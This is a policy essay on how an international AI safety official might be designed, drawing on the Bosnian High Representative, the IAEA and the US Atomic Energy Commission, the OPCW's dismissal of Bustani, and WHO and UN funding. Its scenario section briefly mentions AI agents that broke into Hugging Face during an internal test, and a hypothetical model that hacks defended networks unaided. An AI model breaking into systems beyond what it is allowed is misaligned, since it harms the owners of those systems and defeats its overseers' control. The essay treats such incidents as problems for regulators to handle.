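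In 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, the president of the country's Serb region, of defying decisions by Christian Schmidt, then High Representative, and Dodik lost his office. Schmidt resigned the following May, reportedly under American pressure (Ferstl 2026, *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*). Ferstl also noted that Petritsch is among those now questioning whether the office should exist. The United States and Italy proposed an Italian diplomat to succeed Schmidt, while Germany and France proposed a French one, and neither side accepted the other's choice (Mondo, *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*). The United States threatened consequences when France, Germany and Britain rejected its candidate (Rathfelder 2026, *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt*).

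Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, has been acting High Representative since 1 July. He said in early December that he would carry out the full mandate until governments agreed on a successor (N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*). The leading European countries want to keep the Bonn powers, according to Katić's *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika*. Russia and China again questioned the office's existence at the Security Council in October, and Bosnia has made no progress on the conditions governments set in 2008 for closing it, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported.

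The powers worked best when tens of thousands of NATO-led troops were in the country and the governments behind the office agreed with one another. Bosnia was also small, poor and dependent on foreign aid. An official trying to overrule the United States or China on AI would have none of these advantages. The powers were meant to be temporary but have lasted nearly thirty years, partly because local politicians could leave unpopular decisions to a foreigner. National AI regulators might likewise leave unpopular decisions to an international official who could issue the orders for them.

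### Market access

A government can put pressure on a foreign developer by setting conditions on access to its market, and it needs no one's permission to do so. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued for tying such conditions to the Paris Call.

The Paris Call, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), relies on national regulators. Its signatories promise to comply strictly, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The developers' promise to shut systems down covers models in training and internal use, and they also promise to disclose known risks. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents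 would help.

The commitment on internal use is valuable because European and Chinese rules are weakest there. Other commitments would be hard to enforce. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that let a friendly consultancy spend two days with a model could plausibly claim to have complied. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

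Support grew quickly after the launch. The Dutch government's list already included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion in Paris, Stanciuc reported, but the US government did not sign.

To turn the Call into a market-access condition, governments would have to replace its principles with requirements a regulator can check. A developer might have to show a report from an evaluator it does not otherwise pay, the date and result of a shutdown test, and a record of reporting incidents on time. A global official could certify these documents once for all participating countries, and each national regulator would then decide under its own law whether to admit the model. Without a shared assessor, 18 governments might each run different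 checks, and companies would concentrate on the most lenient countries.

A regulator's leverage over AI companies depends mostly on the size of its market, so small states such as Barbados would need to set conditions jointly with others. Even a large market can lose products by setting conditions alone. In 2024, Meta withheld some new AI models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Joint conditions would make withdrawal more expensive for companies.

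Powerful governments can also retaliate. Ramos mentioned the OECD's 2021 agreement on a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax, which suffered badly when Trump withdrew American support. Under a rule similar to a market-access condition, if a multinational's home country taxed it too lightly, other countries where it operated could collect the difference. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so, and in June 2025 the Group of Seven agreed to exempt American companies. Bloomberg expects the planned EU proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to cause similar friction. A buyer's threat to close its market is also weaker when the seller's government can cut off the product first, as Washington did in June.

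### One model, from test to restriction

Suppose a developer in California tests a new model, and it breaks into a well-defended network without human help in 26 of 100 attempts. Governments have set the capability threshold at 20 of 100. The developer plans to use the model internally at once and to sell it worldwide in 60 days. The table shows how the case would proceed under a coordinator whose reviewers work by consensus minus one, and under an inspecting official in a system of certified jurisdictions. Suppose also that the United States has joined both arrangements and, for the second, has created a federal regulator.

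| Day | Coordinator with published reviews | Inspecting official with certification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The developer reports the result in confidence | The developer reports the result; the official's staff inside the company check it |
| 5 | The coordinator warns other regulators without naming the developer | The official orders a thirty-day pause in internal use, and the American regulator enforces it |
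| 15 | The AI Office asks every frontier developer whether its model crossed the threshold | The appeal panel rules, if the developer appealed on day 5 |
| 35 | British testers repeat the test, if the developer agrees | The pause lapses unless the board has extended it |
| 60 | The AI Office can keep the model out of the EU; sales start in countries without such powers | Sales start only if the American regulator accepts the safeguards; if it ignores the standards, the board can suspend its certificate |
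| 400 or later | Reviewers publish a report on how the United States handled the case, which it cannot block | Auditors check the regulator again before the board restores the certificate |

The coordinator's promise of confidentiality slows the AI Office down. The office knows from day 5 that somebody has a dangerous model, but it cannot use the report as evidence and has to find the developer through its own questions. The delay is worth accepting if the developer would not have reported without the promise. The review comes much too late to affect this model, but it might persuade the United States to handle the next one better.

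The inspecting official acts sooner, but a pause in sales ordered on day 5 would end on day 35, well before the planned release. The official therefore has to use the order to stop internal use and leave the release to the board and the American regulator. The final sanction is also too severe to be credible. If suspending the certificate shut every American AI product out of member markets, hospitals and ministries that rely on those products would suffer first, and most governments would refuse to do it. The board could instead suspend the certificate only for models above the threshold, which would affect a small number of products and let the rest of the trade continue.

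Closing foreign markets would not stop the developer from running the model in its own laboratory, where only the home state can enforce a halt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. A country with frontier developers would therefore have to give its regulator authority over internal use before either version of the post could deal with a similar case.

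## Whether one official should promote AI and police it

Market-access conditions put more pressure on developers when more countries impose them, so the official would need support from states with no frontier developer. Many of those states would want something in return, and what they could ask for depends on what it means to steer AI toward "beneficial use."

If "beneficial" AI means AI that causes no serious harm, an official responsible for it would test models, circulate warnings and perhaps pause a training run. If it means AI that leaves people better off, including those who could not otherwise afford it or whose language it handles badly, the official would also distribute money, computing power and training. This wider role would attract more governments, but the official might go easy on a developer whose donations the aid programme needed.

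### What poorer states want

Developing countries went into the Bridgetown summit afraid of missing out on AI's benefits, Global Issues reported. Low-income countries have so few incident-response teams that many governments would have nobody to act on a global official's warning. AI also works badly in many of their languages. According to Gates Foundation figures in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*, leading speech-recognition systems have an error rate below 6 per cent in English and above 60 per cent in Yoruba, which tens of millions of West Africans speak. A clinic could not safely use a Yoruba telephone service with that error rate.

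Many governments have not yet planned how to close these gaps. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and the share was 84 per cent among the least developed countries, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

A cap on training runs could harm even countries that cannot carry out such runs, if it made chips scarcer or models more expensive. Cheap subscriptions to American models would not satisfy these governments either. Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said at Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua. The co-chairs of July's Global Dialogue also stressed moving beyond access to AI toward being able to develop, shape and govern it, CADE reported.

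Gill, the UN's technology envoy, thinks safety and access support each other. He argued in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that a shared approach to risk would build the trust that lets AI spread, and that the benefits would follow. That may be true, but governments waiting for the benefits would still want to know who would pay for them.

### The nuclear bargain

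Governments made this trade explicitly with nuclear technology. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN, and the IAEA's statute took effect in 1957. It requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The agency must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes, so inspection began as a condition of aid.

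The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain. In return for states forgoing nuclear weapons and accepting inspections, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members who can help them develop it to do so. The states with nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate on disarmament, and many other members think they have broken that promise.

Most of the agency's aid, which it calls technical cooperation, has little to do with power stations. The agency trains radiotherapy staff, helps plant breeders produce hardier crops, and traces underground water. One of its best-known projects took place on Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar, where tsetse flies infected cattle with a wasting disease. Between 1994 and 1997, aircraft released more than eight million male flies that technicians had sterilised with radiation. Female tsetse flies usually mate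 only once, so those that mated with sterile males had no offspring, and the species disappeared from the island.

Aid like this gives a government with no reactor a reason to belong to the agency and pay attention to its board. The board can also withhold the aid. In March 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the board froze or restricted 22 of the 55 aid projects involving the country. Iran continued to enrich uranium, so losing the aid was evidently not enough to stop it.

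Some of the criticism concerns who receives the help. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that four countries Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism (Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba) had received more than $55 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This does not prove that the aid caused the programmes, because a government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for that kind of help.

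Other critics think the agency's promotional role has distorted its judgement about safety. They often point to a 1959 agreement under which the IAEA and the WHO must consult each other before starting work that affects the other's interests. Anti-nuclear groups say the agreement silenced the WHO on radiation after the Chernobyl accident, but the WHO denies this.

Funding is also a source of conflict. Member states pay for most inspections through compulsory contributions, but for technical cooperation mainly through a voluntary fund with an annual target of a little under €100 million. Developing countries have long complained that this makes their side of the bargain less secure, and have resisted spending more on inspections unless aid also grew. The director general therefore has to satisfy two groups of governments with different ideas of what the agency is for.

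### Why the United States split its commission

The United States once gave both jobs to one agency, then abandoned the arrangement. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and left the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. In the mid-1960s, experts updating an earlier study of reactor accidents for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large plant could kill about 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the update, which came out only in 1973.

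By then the AEC had lost the confidence of many scientists and judges. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's narrow reading of a new environmental law made a "mockery" of the law. The next year, at long public hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactors, some of the commission's own specialists testified that they doubted its assumptions.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

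After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator despite the split. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, and Japan created an independent authority in 2012.

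In 1994, governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety under the IAEA's auspices. It requires each member country to keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. The IAEA itself does both jobs internationally, though it has much less power over reactors than a national regulator has.

Separating the two roles also has a drawback. A regulator that answers only for accidents gets no blame when its caution prevents something useful. In 2024 the US Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. An office responsible only for AI safety might need a similar instruction if, for example, it delayed a system that could diagnose tuberculosis in places without doctors.

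The AEC promoted the industry it regulated, so a safety problem counted against its own success. Most IAEA aid, by contrast, goes to farmers, hospitals and laboratories that its inspectors have little reason to worry about. An AI official could copy the IAEA by paying for clinics and testers rather than promoting developers' products. But it would be harder to keep aid separate from promotion, because the clinics would probably use models from companies under inspection.

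### What a benefits arm could do

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI, which could be the main part of a benefits arm. Under his 2025 design, the fund would start with countries at the lowest of five levels of AI development. Over two to four years it would help each one reach a minimum in skills, data, computing power and usable models, with a national strategy for using them. The 2025 report estimated the cost at $1 billion to $3 billion. In February 2026 Guterres chose the $3 billion figure, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. In November the Bridgetown appeal still named no donors.

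The UN counts 92 member states as especially vulnerable in development terms, and dividing $3 billion equally among them would give each about $33 million. That could pay for training and rented computing, but not for building a frontier model. In Geneva in July, Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). His whole $3 billion fund would be about 0.6 per cent of that.

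The UN report considered funding beyond ordinary donations, such as contributions from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The report cited as an encouraging example an airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health fund. Governments made that charge compulsory, but in the nearly two decades since 2006 it has raised over $2.5 billion, which is less than the AI fund's initial target.

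The benefits arm could also use the UN-supported network of centres of excellence to test models in local languages. Such testing serves both halves of the mandate by finding dangerous mistakes and showing developers what to improve. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said more than 1,000 languages already have the basis to catch up, Berliner Zeitung reported. Incident-response teams would also serve both halves, because they would protect hospitals and banks from human and AI attackers.

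The regional computing pools that participants at Bridgetown suggested are more awkward. At 2025 prices, a tenth of a $3 billion fund would buy about 9,600 H100 chips, not counting buildings and electricity. A thousand of them running at full rated speed could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit on training runs in about twelve days. The official would be distributing the equipment that the inspectors were trying to track. The official could solve this by making inspection a condition of the gift, as the IAEA's original rule did. A shared pool would probably be easier to monitor than a private one, because several governments would have reason to ask what the others were running on it.

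If no international office offers help, countries will get it elsewhere, including perhaps from the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed. The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa in November 2025. A year later, just over a tenth of the money was being used, and UAE exporters had made inquiries worth more than the whole sum, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The export office running the initiative can lend to governments that buy from UAE companies. These loans may be good business for both sides, but the lender will naturally prefer projects that need something the UAE sells.

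### Who decides what is beneficial

Inspectors can often tell whether a use of uranium is peaceful, but people disagree much more about whether a use of AI is beneficial. In his Geneva speech, Guterres praised a tutor that never tires, then warned about children deceived by machines posing as friends. The same product could teach a child or deceive one, depending on how a company designed it and who supervised the child.

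McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that such choices are political even when a scientific body presents them as evidence. He thinks the UN has treated the spread of AI as inevitable and asked only how more countries can take part. Because that spread relies on private investment and infrastructure, he expects it to deepen poorer countries' dependence on the companies whose power worries the UN. The fund could reduce this dependence by paying for open models that local engineers can adapt and for data that stays under local control. It probably couldn't end the dependence, because almost everyone buys advanced chips from the same few suppliers.

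Campaign groups want different priorities. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* called for an approach led by the global South, based on human rights and respectful of environmental limits. Under that approach, a government might reasonably decide that a new data centre's benefits did not justify the water it would use.

The official should not make these choices alone. A better model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the UN report recommends as an example. Each country draws up its own programme, and independent experts judge whether it is technically sound. For AI, member states could add a short list of things the money may never buy, such as tools for tracking political opponents. Recipient governments would choose from the rest, and the safety staff could object only on published safety grounds. A government's wishes may still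 differ from its citizens', so the expert reviewers should hear from the people a project would affect.

Donors could undo all of this by funding only what they liked. Guterres's design therefore includes a steering committee of recipients and donors, technical panels independent of both, and public records of contributions and decisions. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* also argues that any such fund must have safeguards against conflicts of interest.

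### One office, two, or a divided one

Governments could organise the two jobs in three main ways:

| Design | Who is in charge | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office | One official, with one budget for safety and aid | Poorer states have one person to bargain with | The official can trade a safety finding for a donation |
| Two offices | A safety official and the head of a separate fund | Neither can easily influence the other's decisions | A state can take the money and ignore the safety office |
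| One office with separate budgets and reporting lines | One official, with a deputy for each job | Aid and safety duties stay linked, but money cannot move between them | The same person still chooses priorities and promotes staff |

Suppose a cloud company promises 1,000 chips to a Caribbean computing pool, and two months later the safety staff find that the company had hidden a serious incident. A single official would have to decide whether publishing the finding was worth losing the chips, and might persuade themselves that a private warning was enough. With two offices, the safety official would publish and the head of the fund would deal with the company's reaction. In the divided office, the deputy for safety would need the right to publish without the official's approval, and the fund's steering committee would decide what to do about the chips.

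The IAEA has separate departments for safeguards and technical cooperation, with largely separate sources of money, but one director general and one board oversee both. An AI agency would need a stronger separation because it might depend on gifts from the companies it inspects, whereas the IAEA does not depend on gifts from the plants it inspects. Companies under inspection should either give nothing to the benefits arm or pay a fixed charge that they cannot withhold when they dislike a finding. The UN's idea of voluntary contributions from technology platforms would not meet this standard, because companies could withhold them.

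Guterres's design includes an annual report on changes in "AI capability and usage", which is a sensible way to judge a fund. Judging a safety official this way would repeat the AEC's mistake, because every warning that discouraged people from using a model would make the official look worse. Instead, the deputy for benefits could be judged on usage, and the deputy for safety on how quickly warnings reached the people who needed them.

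If the official only coordinates, separate budgets for promotion and safety and a ban on donations from the companies under review would probably be enough. An official who can inspect companies and halt a training run would need full separation of promotion and safety, including a safety deputy whom the official could not dismiss for publishing an unwelcome finding. If governments would not accept those rules, two offices would be safer. The offices could still tie promotion to safety by opening the fund only to states that name an emergency contact, report incidents, and let inspectors see any chips the fund has paid for.

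## Who would appoint, fund and dismiss the official

Protecting an honest deputy from the official achieves little if one government can have the official dismissed. Officials probably won't do the job properly if they can be dismissed for it, but if nobody can remove them, they could misuse their inspection powers for years. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states destroy their chemical weapons, faced this problem in 2002, when they dismissed their first director-general, José Bustani.

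### The Bustani case

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took charge when the OPCW began work in 1997. Its members reappointed him by acclamation in May 2000, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, praised his leadership in a 2001 letter, according to a 2005 Associated Press investigation published in the Sun Journal.

By early 2002 the United States wanted the head of the OPCW removed. Its published complaints were mostly about management. The OPCW could carry out only 55 per cent of the inspections it had planned for that year, which the Americans blamed on his handling of money and he blamed on a budget they had kept too small. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that they also accused him of threatening punitive inspections of factories in five countries that had complained to him. An American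 official said the last straw was his attempt to remove his Australian deputy.

The two sides also disagreed about Iraq. Bustani was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors to Baghdad while the Bush administration was claiming that Iraq still had chemical weapons. John Bolton, the under-secretary of state who ran the campaign against him, said Iraq had nothing to do with Bustani's responsibilities. Avis Bohlen, one of Bolton's deputies, told the Associated Press that the Iraq initiative made Bolton decide Bustani had to go. Bustani also said Bolton had pressed him to overlook some U.S. inspection results and to hire particular Americans. Governments and officials both have reasons to slant such accounts, and Bustani may have been both inconvenient to the United States and a poor manager.

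The United States first asked Brazil to arrange Bustani's departure. Bolton then went to The Hague and gave him 24 hours to resign, according to Bustani's account in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. When he refused, the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for his resignation. On 21 March, 17 members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes. The United States then called a special session of all the member states.

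The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget and had hinted that it would withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. He told the delegates that Washington had paid six million of the 12 million euros it owed that year, and asked whether the organisation's independence was "this cheap" (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002)). On 22 April the members removed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Germany, India and Japan voted for his removal, Brazil, China and Russia voted against it, and France abstained (OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002)).

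The treaty had no rule for dismissing a director-general. The session therefore applied its usual rule for important decisions, which required two-thirds of the members present and voting and ignored abstentions. A simple majority of those voting yes or no would also have removed him, but three stricter rules would have kept him in office:

| Rule | Votes needed | Votes for removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
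| Two-thirds of yes and no votes (the rule used) | 37 of 55 | 48 | Removed |
| Two-thirds, counting abstentions | 66 of 98 | 48 | Stays |
| Majority of all member states | 73 of 145 | 48 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of all member states | 97 of 145 | 48 | Stays |

Washington would have lobbied harder under a stricter rule, and some of the 43 might have given way. But even the mildest of the three rules would have required 18 more governments to support the dismissal openly.

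Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Geneva, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision beyond the tribunal's reach, and that members' lack of confidence was reason enough. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that ending an official's contract early was an administrative decision, whatever the motive, and called the members' reasons "extremely vague". It reasoned that if members could dismiss the head of an organisation at will, its officials would be exposed to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had defended themselves before an independent and impartial body.

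The tribunal awarded Bustani the salary he would have earned until May 2005, 50,000 euros in moral damages (he had asked for a million) and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back. The ruling came too late to protect the organisation's independence, because the members had already replaced him a year earlier with Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat. The OPCW paid the damages, so the governments that had organised his removal bore only their usual share of the cost.

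### Three ways to choose a head

The heads of the IAEA and the WHO and the UN Secretary-General get their jobs in quite different ways:

| | IAEA director general | WHO director-general | UN Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Member states | Member states; the Executive Board then picks up to three | Member states |
| Who chooses | The 35-member board, with approval from all members | All members, by secret ballot | The Security Council recommends one candidate; the General Assembly appoints |
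| Who can block | 12 board members | No single state | Any of the five permanent Council members |
| Term | Four years, with no limit on renewals in the statute | Five years, renewable once | Five years by custom; nobody has served more than two terms |
| Dismissal | No procedure in the statute's article on staff | Only for reasons of "exceptional gravity", after a hearing and with six months' notice | No procedure in the UN Charter |

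The WHO has the clearest rules, set out in the World Health Assembly's *Contract of the Director-General* (2022), which also sends any dispute over the contract to a tribunal. WHO's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) adds that staff who run for the top job must go on leave, so that they cannot campaign while working. The WHO will use these rules again in May 2027, when members choose a successor to Tedros.

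The IAEA's board needs a two-thirds majority to choose a director general, which can be hard to reach. In 2009 it voted six times over two days without choosing between Yukiya Amano of Japan and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, and had to reopen nominations (PBS, 2009). Amano won that July by 23 votes to 11, reaching two-thirds only because one member abstained. The same majority can protect an incumbent. The United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had disputed its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. It needed 12 of the 35 members to block him, could not find them, and dropped its opposition in 2005. ElBaradei was also a well-known public figure, unlike Bustani, which probably made him harder to remove.

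The UN Secretary-General depends most directly on the Security Council's five permanent members, because any one of them can veto an appointment or reappointment. In 1996, 14 of the Council's 15 members supported a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly formally makes the appointment, but Sievers and Daws (2025) found in *Issues emerging with respect to the 2026 appointment of the next Secretary-General* that it has accepted every recommendation the Council has made.

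### The search for Guterres's successor

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. The public part of the process has become more open. Candidates must publish a vision statement and disclose who funds their campaigns, and they answer questions in webcast sessions, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The decisive part happens in private straw polls, where members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate.

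On 30 November the tenth of these polls failed to produce a winner. The results leaked, as they usually do, and Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* gave the figures for four of the eight candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraging votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
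| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

A formal recommendation needs nine votes and no veto. Grynspan had 11, so only a veto could block her. The powers that discouraged her did not have to identify themselves or give a reason. allAfrica's *Liberia Seeks Breakthrough On Next UN Secretary General* reported that when reporters raised this with Lewis Brown, the Liberian ambassador who chairs the Council in December, he said all the members shared the aim of finding the best candidate. He gave no date for another poll.

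The UN Charter does not say what should happen if the Security Council cannot agree on a new Secretary-General, as Massoud (2026) noted in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador, said the Council might need contingency plans, and some diplomats expected one of the UN's under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker. Governments have improvised before. In 1950, when the Soviet Union refused to accept a second term for Trygve Lie, the General Assembly extended his term by three years without the Council's recommendation. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in 1961, the Soviet Union wanted three people to run the UN together, and governments compromised by appointing U Thant as acting Secretary-General.

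A vacancy would be more dangerous in an AI post than in most others, because a thirty-day pause could lapse or an incident report could go unread while governments argued. The founding agreement should therefore make the deputy acting head, with full powers, from the day a term ends without a successor. A government that disliked strong officials might still block every candidate to keep a weak deputy in charge, so the acting head should not be someone that government chose.

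Grossi's term at the IAEA runs until December 2027, and he has spent much of 2026 reporting on Iran to the permanent members whose support he needs for his candidacy. Nobody has shown that this changed anything he reported. But an agency head seeking a higher post has a reason to avoid offending those who can grant it, even if reappointment is banned. An AI safety official would need a rule against taking another senior international post for a few years after leaving office.

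### How money controls an office

Members fund international organisations mainly through assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues set largely by the size of each member's economy, and voluntary contributions, which are gifts that donors usually give for a specified purpose. Gifts have made up more than four-fifths of the WHO's income in recent years, and its biggest donors, including the private Gates Foundation, have had a large say in which diseases it works on. An AI office that relied on gifts would find it easier to pay for training courses than for an inspection that a donor disliked.

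Dues leave the official freer, as long as governments pay them. A state that falls about two years behind usually loses its vote, which deters small countries more than large ones. More than a dozen states could not vote at the OPCW's special session because they were behind on their dues, while the United States could, even though it had threatened to hold back six million euros.

The WHO has since lost its largest contributor. Trump ordered the US withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States had given about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, and it left without paying some $260 million in dues, which the WHO had no means of collecting. The WHO cut its proposed budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, or about a fifth. In late 2025 it expected its posts to fall by about a quarter, from 9,401 in January 2025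 to 7,030 by the middle of 2026. The US withdrawal does not account for all of these cuts, because other governments also reduced their aid. Members agreed in May 2025 to raise their dues by 20 per cent, which helped but did not fill the gap.

The UN has a similar problem with the United States, which is still a member but owed most of the record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues at the end of 2025. In January 2026 Guterres warned member states of "imminent financial collapse". An old rule adds to the problem by making the UN credit unspent money back to its members, even when it went unspent because members had paid late or not at all.

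Obedience does not reliably bring in money either. Global Issues' *A Single Seven Year Term for the UN Secretary General?* (2020) described a UN close to insolvency "in spite of its compliant posture". Bustani similarly warned the OPCW's members that his departure would not fill the budget.

An AI safety office could be small enough to escape much of this pressure. With 300 staff, each costing $300,000 a year including travel and secure offices, its budget would be $90 million, and a member paying 22 per cent would contribute just under $20 million. If members together paid in a reserve of that size when they joined, the office could survive a year without its largest contributor. Capping any member's share at 10 per cent would reduce the pressure further, though middle-sized countries would have to pay more. Money cannot replace everything a large state provides, such as access to the developers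 on its territory.

### Staff, secrets and immunity

Companies could influence the office more quietly through the people it hires. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of its British counterpart, had both worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first chair of the International Network, joined Anthropic after she left the government. None of these job changes was improper, and an inspectorate that refused to hire such people would struggle to understand developers' explanations.

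Staff could have conflicts of interest because of shares they still own or jobs they hope to get next. An inspector who owns shares in AI companies could gain or lose a lot of money from one finding, so staff should sell those shares before they start. The WHO contract stops the director-general from doing other business or taking outside pay for work related to the WHO, but it has no rule about later jobs. An AI office would need one, and would probably have to pay people to follow it. At the WHO head's net salary of about $195,000, a two-year ban on joining an AI company would cost about $390,000 for the official alone. Some good candidates would still turn down the job, because the leading companies pay senior researchers far more.

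Inspectors' files would interest governments as much as companies. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets or take instructions from outside, and member states promise not to try to influence the staff. Members do not always respect such promises. Bustani said that soon after he first took office at the OPCW, one state tried to make him hand over every inspection report, and he refused. An AI inspectorate would hold details of unpublished weaknesses and training methods, which a rival developer or an intelligence agency could use at once. The inspectorate could keep each developer's files separate, record who opened them, and bar inspectors from working on companies based in their own country. The last rule would make inspections harder to staff, since so many specialists are American or Chinese.

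Secrecy can also hide the office's own mistakes, so someone outside the official's chain of command, perhaps an auditor, should be able to read everything and report to the members.

National courts generally cannot try international officials for what they do in their jobs, and the most senior officials have broader protection, much like ambassadors. This immunity stops a government from arresting an inspector over an unwelcome report, but it also stops a company from suing an inspector who leaked its designs. The organisation can waive an official's immunity, and the Security Council decides whether to waive the UN Secretary-General's. An AI office should promise in advance to waive immunity for bribery and deliberate leaks, and to pay compensation when its staff cause a loss by breaking the rules.

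Organisations are slow to investigate their own leaders. The World Health Assembly approved its first procedure for investigating a director-general in 2025, after six years of debate. The procedure has serious gaps, as Health Policy Watch's *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General* explained. The WHO's own investigators, who work under the director-general, must first find that a complaint deserves a closer look. An outside investigator then takes over, but the Executive Board can stop the case before a full inquiry begins. Officials can still be removed for misconduct. The WHO's board ended the contract of Takeshi Kasai, its Western Pacific director, after staff accused him of abusive and racist behaviour, Gulf Times reported. The board acted more than a year after the first public allegations.

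### Safeguards and their costs

A non-renewable term would stop the official from softening findings to win reappointment. In 1996, two former UN officials proposed a single seven-year term for the Secretary-General. Members would have to keep a poor official for longer, however, and could not reappoint a good one. Governments might also listen less to the official in the last year or two. These drawbacks seem acceptable for an inspecting official, because the temptation to please members is strongest in that post.

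Rules on removal should depend on the powers of the post. In 2002 the OPCW argued that a head who has lost members' confidence cannot run the organisation, and the argument had some merit. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, a legal commentary, notes that the head of an international organisation is more than an ordinary employee, which complicates court review of a dismissal. A coordinator works entirely through trust, so a majority of all the members could reasonably end the appointment with six months' notice and no proof of misconduct. An inspecting official will lose the trust of some members by doing the job properly. Removing that official should require a finding of grave misconduct or incapacity by an independent panel, and then a two-thirds vote of all the members, with abstentions counting against removal.

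Such a high bar could leave a dangerous official in charge for months. The panel should therefore be able to suspend the official immediately, on full pay, while it investigates and the deputy takes over. A government could abuse this too, by making accusations whenever it wanted to stop an inspection. Inspections and orders already under way should therefore continue during a suspension, which would remove much of the incentive to make such accusations.

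A tribunal's review of a dismissal needs a deadline to be useful. Bustani waited almost a year for a ruling on his complaint, and his successor started work within days of his filing it. Members of an AI office could agree to give the tribunal 60 days and not to fill the post permanently until it had ruled. Some governments would object to letting judges decide who leads an agency with security powers. To address that objection, the judges could rule only on whether the members had followed the rules and had evidence for the charge.

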